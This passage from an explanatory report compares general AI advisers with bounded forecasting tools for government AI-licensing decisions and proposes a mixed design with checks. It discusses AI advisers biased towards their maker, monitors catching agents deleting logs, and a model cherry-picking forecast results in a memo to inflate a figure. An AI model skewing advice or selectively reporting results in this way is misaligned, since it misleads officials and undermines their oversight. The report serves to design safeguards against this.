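The institute is concerned with agents, and monitors can catch an agent when it takes a harmful action, such as deleting a log. Advice involves no such action, and a memo that recommends delay because the model is biased towards its maker may look the same as one that recommends delay because the evidence is weak. Visible reasoning therefore matters more for an adviser than for an agent, and its decline is a reason not to rely on an AI adviser for decisions that nobody can check afterwards.

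### What bounded tools inherit

Leading forecasting systems run on general models, so they share many of these weaknesses. A system may pick up the user's opinion from the wording of a question. Its explanation can be persuasive and wrong, and the reasoning it shows may not be how it reached its forecast. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* also warns that ministries and allies that rely on the same few models may all make the same mistake at once.

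Scoring catches general inaccuracy but can miss a bias that affects only a few questions. Suppose a forecaster is 20 percentage points too favourable to its maker on 1% of questions and otherwise perfectly calibrated. The bias adds an average of 0.2² × 0.01 = 0.0004 to its Brier score, which is too little to notice. An agency should therefore score questions about AI companies separately and compare forecasts from models with different makers.

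Bounded tools avoid some of the risk. A tool that returns a number and a short explanation can't overwhelm an official with claims, and a read-only tool can't act on a hidden aim.

### Which questions need a general adviser?

The table applies the choice to what the licensing official needs to know.

| What the official needs to know | Is a bounded tool enough? | What a general model could add | What people still have to do |
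|---|---|---|---|
| What today's models can do | No, it takes direct testing | Summaries of test results | Obtain access and judge the danger |
| What is likely within a year | Mostly | Better questions | Choose the questions that matter |
| Whether a sudden jump is coming | No, nobody has a proven indicator | Possible warning signs | Plan for several cases |
| What each option would lead to | Only partly, since causal forecasts are weak | New options and possible side effects | Judge which estimates to believe |
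| What rivals are doing | For sorting and counting | Rival explanations that combine sources | Obtain secret or inside information |
| Whether an agreement is holding | Often, for large sites | Explanations for odd readings | Inspect, and decide what counts as a violation |
| Whether a file is genuine | Sometimes | A list of other evidence to check | Trace the original and contact the source |
| Whether the benefits justify the costs | No | Arguments on each side | Decide |

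General models are most useful when officials need ideas, such as new options or rival explanations. Bad ideas do limited harm, because an official can read an option and reject it. A bounded tool is better when someone will act on a specific figure, because the figure should come from a method with a track record.

The decision in the last row would stay with people even if the adviser were much better than today's models. Deciding how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of an accident is a choice between values, and voters can hold a minister responsible for it. Alexander similarly thinks an AI should describe what the world might look like under each presidential candidate and discuss with the voter which of those worlds they prefer, without picking a candidate.

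### A general model that calls scored tools

A mixed design would let a general model do the open-ended work and send anything measurable to bounded tools. For the licensing decision, it could work like this:

1. The official describes the problem without stating a preference, and writes down their own initial estimate separately.
2. The general model suggests several options and the precise questions on which the choice depends. The official edits both lists.
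3. The model sends each question to the right tool, such as a forecaster, a database of chip sales or a provenance checker.
4. Software copies the tools' results straight into the memo, with each tool's past accuracy on similar questions. The general model can comment on the numbers but cannot change them.
5. A model from a different company argues against the memo and looks for missing evidence.
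6. The official makes the decision and signs it. The agency later scores the forecasts, including the official's.

The general model could still mislead, because it chooses which tool results to discuss. Suppose it runs five versions of a question through a forecasting tool and gets 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 23%, but if the model cited only the two highest in a memo, the forecast would appear to be about 35%. The software should therefore record every tool call in a log that the model cannot edit.

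A government could test each part of this design. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* proposes dividing foreign policy work into tasks such as mapping the actors, generating options and tracking compliance, with an accountable person combining the results. Experts can partly score even a list of options by checking whether each option is legal, whether the list covers the main trade-offs and whether it includes a way to avoid escalation. This weakens the argument that open-ended work cannot be measured, although critics may fairly object that a scoring scheme can oversimplify political disagreements.

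The same proposal calls for comparing people alone, a model alone, and people working with a model. To test people working with a model, an agency could give some teams a general adviser, some the separate tools and others both, then have experts grade the memos without knowing which team wrote them. No published study seems to have done this for AI policy, so the arguments that only a general adviser would be good enough and that bounded tools would be enough are both untested.
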